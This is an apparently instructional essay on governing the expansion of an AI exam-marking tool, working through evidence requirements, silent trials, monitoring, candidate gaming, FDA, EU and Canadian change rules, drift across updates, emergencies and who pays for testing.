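A high average over many tasks does not measure the error rate for one group or one type of question. In the earlier example of the board's candidates, 5,000 recent arrivals received more than half of the serious errors while the overall rate stayed just under 1%. These errors would be even harder to see in a broad record, where they would be a tiny fraction of all the answers. In the GCSE benchmark, a different model performed best in each of the three subjects. Some of the results were close, so this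 could be chance, but it does not support relying on a model's general performance instead of new evidence.

A more capable model can even make new kinds of error. Suppose a candidate explains the cold spoon using a correct idea from university physics that the mark scheme doesn't credit. A weak program would miss the idea, but a strong model might recognise it and award a mark that no examiner would be allowed to give. Whether it does depends on how well it follows the mark scheme, and a board can find that out only by testing it with that scheme.

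The model's opacity also increases the need for evidence. An expert can judge whether the features in a feature-based program suit a new question, but nobody can inspect a language model in this way. Ofqual quotes Casabianca and colleagues, who conclude that language models therefore need more careful fairness checks than other scoring models. Opacity makes it harder to predict where expanding a language model's use will fail, even though the model's flexibility makes expansion attractive.

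*More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a similar warning from a 2026 speech by Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator. He said that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, "particularly when dealing with cases not anticipated in advance". He also thinks AI is not as good at marking as enthusiasts claim, because it makes mistakes, hallucinates and reflects biases. The reported speech includes no error rates, and his claim about marking is hard to reconcile with the GCSE results. His warning about unanticipated cases is better supported, because a test can include only cases that somebody thought of or happened to sample.

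### Delay, harm and watching

Suppose the tool already decides marks on one paper, and the board wants to extend this to another with a million answers. Examiners make serious errors on 1% of them, or 10,000. If the tool's performance carries over, its rate will be 0.1%, and the expansion will prevent 9,000 errors in the first summer. If it doesn't, suppose the rate will be 3%, and the expansion will add 20,000. Let p be the probability that performance carries over. If the only alternative is to wait a year, expanding reduces the expected number of errors when:

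> p × 9,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

This is true when p is above 69%. A board that is 80% sure would expect to prevent 3,200 errors by going ahead without testing. Anyone who refuses an expansion out of caution should consider this calculation, because the old system's errors are easy to overlook when nobody has to take responsibility for them.

The calculation changes if the board can test the tool first without delaying its use by a year. For most exam papers it can, because past answers are already in storage and examiners are less busy in winter. If the test reliably shows whether the tool works, the board can prevent 9,000 errors with a working tool and avoid the 20,000 that a faulty one would add. With an 80% chance that the tool works, testing first raises the expected benefit from 3,200 errors prevented to 7,200. The test requires senior examiners to spend about 100 hours double-marking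 3,000 answers, which is 0.6% of the time it takes to mark the paper once.

Delay is a stronger argument against requiring new evidence when the qualification is small, or when there are no past answers to test the tool on, as with a new qualification. For example, an exam with 2,000 candidates and ten answers each takes about 333 hours to mark at one minute per answer, so a 100-hour test would add 30% to the marking time. Ofqual expects AI marking to remain more practical in exams that repeatedly test the same skill in similar candidates, such as English language tests, because the same evidence can be used for many sittings.

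Requiring a fixed-size test for every new use would keep tools out of small qualifications even where they would help. A bridging study, a smaller study of whether existing evidence still holds for a new use, is a fair compromise if there is already good evidence from similar qualifications. But a trainee nurse who fails a test that 200 people take loses as much as one who fails a test that 20,000 take, and she shouldn't get a less reliable mark because testing the tool was expensive. If the board can't afford to gather enough evidence for the tool to decide marks, it can still use the tool to check examiners' marking.

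Poor performance matters less when the tool is used for checking, because it mainly wastes second examiners' time. But that time is limited. If the tool made serious errors on 10% of a million new answers, it would send roughly 100,000 of them to second examiners, and the board has booked only enough for 60,000. A short trial would reveal this problem before the tool was used more widely.

#### What it takes to watch properly

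Supporters of the permissive view can reply that good monitoring limits the harm a failure does. At the assumed rate of 3%, the invented board's daily check of 500 answers would contain about 15 serious errors. The one-day alarm sounds at 8, so it would have a 98% chance of catching the failure on the first day. By then the tool would have marked 50,000 answers and added about 1,000 serious errors, and examiners could re-mark all of those answers before results day.

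This is a good reply for exams, where weeks pass between marking and results, but a much weaker one for sepsis, where a missed patient may need treatment within hours. It also depends on examiners being free to take over and on the failure being large enough to show in the daily total. A failure that affected only Welsh speakers or a single question might never set off the alarm. The fault in the IELTS marking software lasted about two years, even though the provider was using the software every day.

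Over 20 days, the daily checks require two senior examiners to mark each of 10,000 answers, more than three times the work of the test on past answers. Expanding before gathering new evidence therefore saves effort only if the board monitors the tool less carefully than it should. If the board is willing to do this much marking, it can run the new use as a silent trial and get the same information without putting results at risk.

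The comparison with off-label medicine supports the permissive view less than it first seems to. Use can produce better evidence in marking than in medicine, because two examiners can establish within a day whether a mark was right, while a doctor whose patient recovers can't be sure the medicine was responsible. But off-label prescribing has safeguards that marking lacks. The doctor knows the patient, usually sees her again and can stop the treatment, and the patient can refuse it. A candidate can't refuse the tool, and nobody who knows her work checks whether the result makes sense. A doctor's mistaken idea also affects only her own patients, while an exam board's would affect 100,000 people at once.

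The medical comparison does help separate evidence that carries over from evidence that doesn't. Much of what doctors know about a drug's side effects still applies when they prescribe it for a different condition, but they can't assume it works for that condition. Likewise, a board that extends its tool to geography doesn't need to test again whether the system can handle 50,000 answers a day or keep candidates' names secure, as long as the operating conditions are the same. But it does need to find out how often the tool gives a good geography answer the wrong mark.

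### Effects that appear only in use

An exam board can fairly object that it can't test the tool on questions nobody has answered yet. A short silent trial when marking begins deals with most of this objection, but it can't show how people will behave once they know that the tool's mark counts.

Ofqual warns that candidates could learn to write in a style the tool rewards, perhaps bland or flowery, that is unrelated to the subject. It also quotes Ho (2024), who wrote that even a scoring method with no initial bias can become open to gaming as candidates learn how it works.

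Suppose the board's tool gives one extra mark to any answer that contains a list of scientific terms. In the silent trial, 1% of answers include such a list. In a sample of 3,000, that is 30 answers marked one mark too high. None of these is a serious error, and the average mark per answer rises by only 0.01, so the tool passes. Two years after its marks start to count, teachers have passed on the trick and 30% of answers include a list. The average candidate now gains 3 undeserved marks out of 40, and a candidate who uses the trick in all ten answers gains 10. Candidates at schools that haven't heard of it are the worst affected.

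The board can gather some of this evidence early. It could ask 200 students to write practice answers, tell half of them that software will do the marking, and offer a small prize for high marks. Both the software and examiners would then mark all the answers. If the software's marks exceed the examiners' by more in the group that was told, those students have found a weakness in the software. This would take an afternoon at a few schools. However, 200 students with a small prize won't search as hard as thousands of teachers whose schools depend on the results, so a test that finds no weakness wouldn't show that there are none.

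Ofqual is concerned that if software replaces large numbers of examiners, fewer teachers will learn to assess well and bring that knowledge back to their classrooms. A trial on one paper could not detect this. Ten separate expansions might each pass their tests but together leave the board without enough experienced examiners to check the tool or replace it. Somebody therefore has to review their combined effect from time to time.

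Public trust is just as hard to test in advance, because people have no reason to object to a trial that affects nobody. Ofqual recalls that changes to grading in England during the pandemic, including the use of algorithms, provoked strong reactions. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that a marking system could be technically perfect and still fail if people don't understand how it works or who is responsible for mistakes. If he is right, evidence of accuracy alone could not justify sole use. A board could reply that people also trust examiners without knowing how they reach their marks, but candidates know that an examiner has read their work, and they haven't agreed to give that up.

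For these effects the permissive view is correct, because the evidence can come only from use. That is a reason to limit the first expansion to a random group of schools, and to compare the tool's marks with examiners' reference marks again in the second and third years, when teachers have had time to adapt. It doesn't excuse a board from measuring accuracy beforehand, which it can do without anyone reacting to the tool. The invented board adds the principle to its authorisation:

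Every expansion requires some new evidence on how accurately the tool marks answers to the added questions and from the added candidates, and on how it performs in its new role. Evidence from an existing use counts towards the new one only where the board can explain why it still applies. The board needs more new evidence when a wrong mark could do more harm or would be harder to correct in time. It obtains this evidence before the tool can affect results. Where an effect can appear only in use, the board names it in advance, limits the number of candidates and states when it will measure the effect.

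## Deciding a request to expand or change the tool

The invented board's authorisation now requires some new evidence for every expansion, but it doesn't give the director a way to decide how much. Suppose that in October, after the tool's first summer, she has five requests to decide. Colleagues want to use the tool on next year's science questions, on a geography paper and on answers in Welsh. The head of operations wants it to mark alone, and the supplier wants to replace the language model with a newer one.

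### Six steps

The person requesting the change completes the first three steps. The reviewer from outside the project checks that work and completes the next two steps, and the director completes the last.

1. Describe the change so that a clerk could check it. "Wider use in the humanities" is too vague, but "questions 1 to 10 of the geography paper" is fine.
2. Compare the change with the authorised scope and operating conditions, and list every entry that would be different.
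3. State which earlier evidence still applies, and why.
4. Choose the missing evidence, and fix the sample size and pass mark before anyone sees a result.
5. Set the stage at which the new use starts.
6. Grant, limit or refuse the request in writing, with an end date.

The comparison in step 2 often reveals changes that the request didn't mention. Geography answers contain place names, for example, so the handwriting recognition has to read words that didn't appear in science answers.

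For step 4, the reviewer should pick the least demanding evidence that could reveal the failure she is worried about. In August, the US medical regulator, the FDA (2026), published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of evidence in the FDA paper, from tests on past patient data, through "shadow deployment" (a silent trial), to a full prospective study. The FDA paper also distinguishes software that works under a clinician's constant supervision from software that acts alone. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy, but a board could use the same range of evidence.

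Small technical changes don't need all six steps. If a scanner breaks and the centre replaces it with a listed model, an acceptance check and a log entry are enough.

### Changes approved in advance

American law lets the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, a device's maker needs no new application for a change that follows a plan the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without the change, so the maker can't sell an unfinished device and promise to fix it later.

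The FDA explains what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, dated August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new application. The invented board can use the same format for next year's science questions, which would otherwise need a new request every year.

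| Part of the plan | What a device maker states | The board's plan for new science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes | Up to ten new questions each summer, answered in words and worth at most 4 marks, with every creditworthy point in the mark scheme |
| Modification protocol | The data, any retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update | A silent trial on 3,000 live answers, 300 for each question, with at most 20 serious errors. The board drops any question with 6 or more |
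| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | A wrong flag costs a second examiner about a minute. The plan lapses if the model changes, because the board tested the old one |

After making a planned change, the maker tests the new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. The maker also has to follow the protocol exactly. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application.

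A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. In another example, a program helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. The maker may extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but needs a new application to use a thermal camera or offer the program directly to patients. Similarly, suppose the maker of a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays retrains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs. Even if it does this just as accurately, the FDA would still want a new application, because nobody reviewed that use or the method of testing it.

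A reviewer who approves changes in advance has to judge something that doesn't exist yet. They can do that for ten more questions of a familiar type, but not for "any improvement to the tool".

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act starts from the opposite end, with a duty to reassess and an exception for planned changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that has been through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. This applies even if the current user simply keeps using the changed system and nobody else receives it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, suggests the following order of questions:

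1. Could the change affect whether the system complies with the Act? A new operating system or software architecture might.
2. Has the system's intended purpose changed?
3. If the answer to either question is yes, does the exception apply? It covers systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider specified the changes in advance and assessed them at the start.
4. If the exception doesn't apply, the changed system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

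The exception may not cover replacing one pinned language model with another, because the recital describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it works, which a pinned model doesn't do. A supplier could argue that the same reasoning should cover any change it planned and assessed at the start, but it should get legal advice before swapping models on that basis.

Both the American and the European rules depend heavily on how the supplier words the tool's purpose. A tool described as "marking short written answers" can move from science to geography without a change of purpose, but one described as "marking science answers" can't. Suppliers therefore have a reason to choose broad wording, so the board should compare each request with the scope it set, not with the supplier's description.

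### Canada's rule on changes of scope

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says Canadian departments must review, approve and update their published impact assessments on a schedule, and also after a change to a system's functionality or scope of use. An earlier text of the Directive on Automated Decision Making required only review and updating. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed adding approval, which means somebody now has to accept the new answers as well as enter them.

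The Government of Canada expects a new questionnaire for a significant modification, and perhaps new privacy, security and legal reviews. If the new answers put the system at a higher impact level, stricter requirements apply. The Canadian rule is good at catching changes of scope because it doesn't depend on whether they are "substantial". But a department can complete a questionnaire without marking any new cases, so an exam board needs the accuracy tests as well.

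### The five requests

The director's decisions are as follows.

| Request | Main risk | New evidence | Starting stage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's science questions | The tool fails on a question unlike those it has marked | 2,000 past answers, 50 from each of 40 more questions | Silent trial for a week, then checking | Grant through a pre-approved plan |
| Geography answers | Mark schemes that don't list every good answer | 1,000 past answers, and more from small groups | Silent trial, then checking | Limit to questions with a complete list of creditworthy points |
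| Answers in Welsh | Misread handwriting and misunderstood answers | 300 translated answers, then 3,000 live ones | Silent trial | Limit to the silent trial until the tool passes |
| From second marker to sole use | Every error becomes a result | 10,000 routine and 10,000 difficult answers | None | Refuse |
| The supplier's new model | Harsher or more generous marks | 10,000 answers that the board has already checked | Silent trial | Grant if it passes in winter |

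#### Next year's science questions

The board has tested the tool on ten past questions and on this summer's ten. Even if it did well on all 20, it could still fail on up to about one question in seven. Testing it on another 40 past questions would bring the total to 60, and if it did well on all of them, that limit would fall below 5%, as the previous section explained. Two senior examiners would need about 67 hours in total to mark 50 answers to each of the 40 questions.

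The board counts a question as failed if the tool makes 3 or more serious errors in 50. A question with a 10% serious error rate would fail about 89% of the time, while one with the usual rate of 0.5% would almost never fail. The yearly silent trial then covers the new questions themselves.

#### The Welsh answers

Suppose 2,000 candidates in Wales answer the science paper in Welsh, which makes 20,000 answers a year. The board can't assume its English error rate applies to these answers, since both the handwriting recognition and the model may be weaker in Welsh. The board also needs to check the Welsh regulator's rules.

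A cheap first test is to have a translator translate 300 English answers into Welsh and copy them out by hand, then have the tool mark the copies. The tool has already marked the originals, so any difference in marks comes from the language or the copying. If the marks for 8 or more answers change by at least 2, the board takes the request no further. Passing isn't enough for approval, because a translator's Welsh won't contain the spelling mistakes and borrowed English words that a 16-year-old's would.

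The board therefore tests the tool on 3,000 live answers during a silent trial. This takes bilingual examiners 100 hours, nearly a third of the time it takes to mark the whole paper. They could use those hours to give 6,000 answers a second mark instead. If 1% of answers contain a serious examiner error, second marking would catch about 60 errors, whereas a working tool that finds three-quarters of the errors would catch 150. Even with only a 50% chance that the tool works, the test is slightly better in the first year (75 expected catches against 60), and much better if the tool stays in use for several years.

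#### From second marker to sole use

So far, the tool's mark has been only a second opinion that can send an answer to another examiner. The head of operations thinks the tool should mark alone because it makes serious errors on 0.5% of answers, while examiners make them on 1%.

He is wrong to compare the tool with an examiner working alone, because it would replace examiners whose work it checks. Those examiners leave about 2,500 serious errors in a million answers, whereas the tool alone would leave 5,000. Using only the tool would therefore double the number of serious errors, even though it is twice as accurate as an examiner working alone.

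The director refuses the request and doesn't order the test. Ofqual doesn't allow AI as the sole marker, so no test result could change her decision, and double-marking 20,000 answers would take 667 hours. If the rule changes, the request will still have to go through the stages and meet the error limits in the board's timetable.

#### The supplier's new model

This request takes the least work to test because the board already has reference marks for 10,000 answers from its daily checks during the summer. Nobody has used those marks to adjust the tool. The new model can mark the same answers in a day, without any new work for examiners.

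The old model made about 50 serious errors in that set, and the board allows the new one up to 60. An equally accurate model would pass about 93% of the time, while one that made serious errors on 0.8% of answers would pass only about 1% of the time. The new model's average mark per answer must also stay within 0.05 of the old one's, which is equivalent to half a mark on a candidate's total. With 10,000 answers marked by both models, the board can measure a shift well below that.

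The supplier may offer its own test results instead. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a file that describes a model, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and that the company selling the device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective. The board should take the same view of a supplier's file.

If the approved new model and new science questions are both introduced next summer and the tool does badly, the board won't know which change caused the problem. It should therefore run the new model on the 60 past and current science questions in winter. The reference marks will exist by then, so this will take almost no extra work.

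### A bridging study for geography

Suppose 5,000 candidates take the geography paper, which has ten short questions worth up to 4 marks each. Marking the 50,000 answers takes about 833 hours. A full test on 3,000 answers would add 100 hours, or 12%. A bridging study on 1,000 answers, 50 from each of 20 past questions, would add 33 hours.

The board first decides what the science results can contribute.

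| Evidence from science | Use for geography |
|---|---|
| The system's speed and security | Applies in full if the operating conditions stay the same |
| Reading the handwriting of 15- to 17-year-olds | Applies in part, but place names need testing |
| The tool's rate of serious errors | Counts at a reduced weight |
| Results for individual questions | Doesn't apply |
| The examiners' own error rate | Doesn't apply, because geography has different examiners |
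| Results for recent arrivals | Doesn't apply, because they may write about places the mark scheme doesn't list |

The tool made 15 serious errors in 3,000 science answers in its silent trial. The reviewer decides in advance to count three science answers as one geography answer, so the science results count as 5 errors in 1,000 answers. Adding 1,000 geography answers brings the total to 2,000, and the board can accept at most 12 errors in that total if it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The tool passes if it makes no more than 7 serious errors on the geography answers. Without the science results, the limit would be 4.

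| True error rate in geography | Chance of passing on geography alone | Chance of passing with the science results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44% | 87% |
| 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 1.5% | Less than 1% | 2% |

Counting the science results makes a good tool twice as likely to pass, but a tool with a 1% error rate in geography also passes about one time in five. The 95% confidence therefore holds only if geography resembles science. The weight of one-third is a judgement, and no formula can show that it shouldn't be one-fifth or zero.

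That risk is acceptable here because the tool only checks examiners. At a 1% error rate, the tool would send about 500 correct marks to second examiners, adding roughly eight hours' work. If the tool's marks were going to count, the board should give the science results no weight and run the full test. The board should also run the full test if 100,000 candidates took geography, because saving 67 hours on a paper that size isn't worth any extra uncertainty.

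The study has to look for particular problems as well as count errors. If recent arrivals make up 5% of candidates, they will write about 50 of the 1,000 answers, so the board adds 250 more of their answers to reach its minimum of 300. The board also leaves out questions that ask for "a city you have studied", because a candidate could write accurately about Lahore or Lagos and no mark scheme can list every correct fact.

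### Many small steps

Small expansions can add up to a tool that does something quite different from what the director first authorised, even if the board refuses every large one. Someone might raise the word limit from 100 to 120, then the mark limit from 4 to 5, then add candidates who use a scribe. Nine expansions of 8% each would double the number of answers, though each would seem too small to need a meeting.

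Accuracy can decline in the same way. Suppose the board accepts an update if its serious error rate is no more than 0.2 percentage points above the previous version's. A tool that starts at 0.5% could pass this test five times and reach 1.5%.

Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it regularly occurred under simple approval policies that didn't limit the overall rate of wrong approvals. Two policies that limited this rate controlled bio-creep without blocking many useful updates. The problem arises partly by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, there is about a 64% chance that it will pass at least one of 20 such updates.

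The invented board keeps a running total of every change since the last full test. Once additions reach 10% of the answers originally authorised, the next request needs a full review, however small it is. Geography adds 5% and Welsh 2%, which leaves 3% before the board reaches that threshold.

The board also compares each new version with the original results, not just the latest ones. In the example above, the second update would already fail, because 0.9% is 0.4 percentage points above the original 0.5%. The supplier may have withdrawn the original model by then, but the board can use its stored marks. American law has a partial version of this safeguard. Many medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, and the U.S. Code bars makers from basing this comparison on a version changed under a pre-approved plan. But the FDA says the changed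 version becomes eligible once it has been cleared in a later application, so drift can still build up from one clearance to the next.

The third remedy is to have the authorisation expire, which catches problems the other two miss. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of controlling these errors work only if the data keep the same pattern throughout. The pattern of exam answers shifts because teaching and questions change every year. When the authorisation expires, the director should therefore review the whole use again with recent answers, not just what has changed since the last renewal.

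### Emergencies

Suppose illness leaves 100,000 answers without examiners five days before the marking deadline, and the head of operations asks to let the tool mark them on its own. The staff shortage makes the request more urgent, but the tool is no more accurate than before and Ofqual's rule still applies.

The director should first consider how much harm a delay would do. Finishing in five days takes 56 extra examiners, each marking 360 answers a day, and finishing in seven takes 40. Results two days late are a nuisance, but a university can hold a place that long. A delay could do more harm in a hospital that lost its only night radiologist. Even if software there has been tested only on daytime patients, using it to decide which scans a remote doctor reads first may be better than reading them in order of arrival, because a patient with a bleed in the brain can't wait.

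An emergency expansion is justified only if waiting would do serious, irreversible harm that the fallback can't prevent. The tool still needs a quick test. Ten senior examiners can double-mark 300 answers in an hour. If the board allows up to 3 serious errors, a tool with a serious-error rate of 0.5% will pass about 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% will almost never pass. This test can only rule out a gross failure, so people must check the results afterwards. The permission should last days, and nobody should be able to cite it later as proof that the wider use was safe.

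### Who pays for the evidence

Whoever wants the change should generally pay for the test, because otherwise they have little reason to request only worthwhile changes. The head of operations pays for the geography test out of the money he hopes to save. The supplier pays when it withdraws a model and the board has to test the replacement. In both cases the money goes to the outside reviewer, who chooses the answers and examiners for the test. If the supplier paid the examiners directly, they might give more favourable marks.

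This principle works badly for small groups. At £30 an hour, the 100 hours of Welsh marking cost £3,000, or £1.50 for each candidate who writes in Welsh. If the board charged only them, they would pay more for the same check on their results. The board should instead spread the cost over 100,000 candidates, at 3p each. Exam boards could also share reference answers for small subjects, as long as each board tests its own version of the tool.

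The invented board adds these terms to its authorisation:

Nobody may expand or change the use of the tool without a written decision by the director, except under a plan she has already approved. Requests for the following summer close on 31 October, and any request she has not granted by 31 January is refused. The reviewer from outside the project chooses the evidence, sets the pass marks before testing and compares every new version with the results of the first authorisation. The board repeats the full test when changes since the last one have together added 10% to the number of answers, or when this authorisation expires. In an emergency, the director and the reviewer may together allow a wider use for up to five days if waiting would cause serious harm that the board could not correct, but they may not allow a use that Ofqual forbids. They inform Ofqual the same day, and examiners re-mark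 every affected answer. Whoever requests a change pays for the evidence, but the board pays where the cost would otherwise fall on a small group of candidates.
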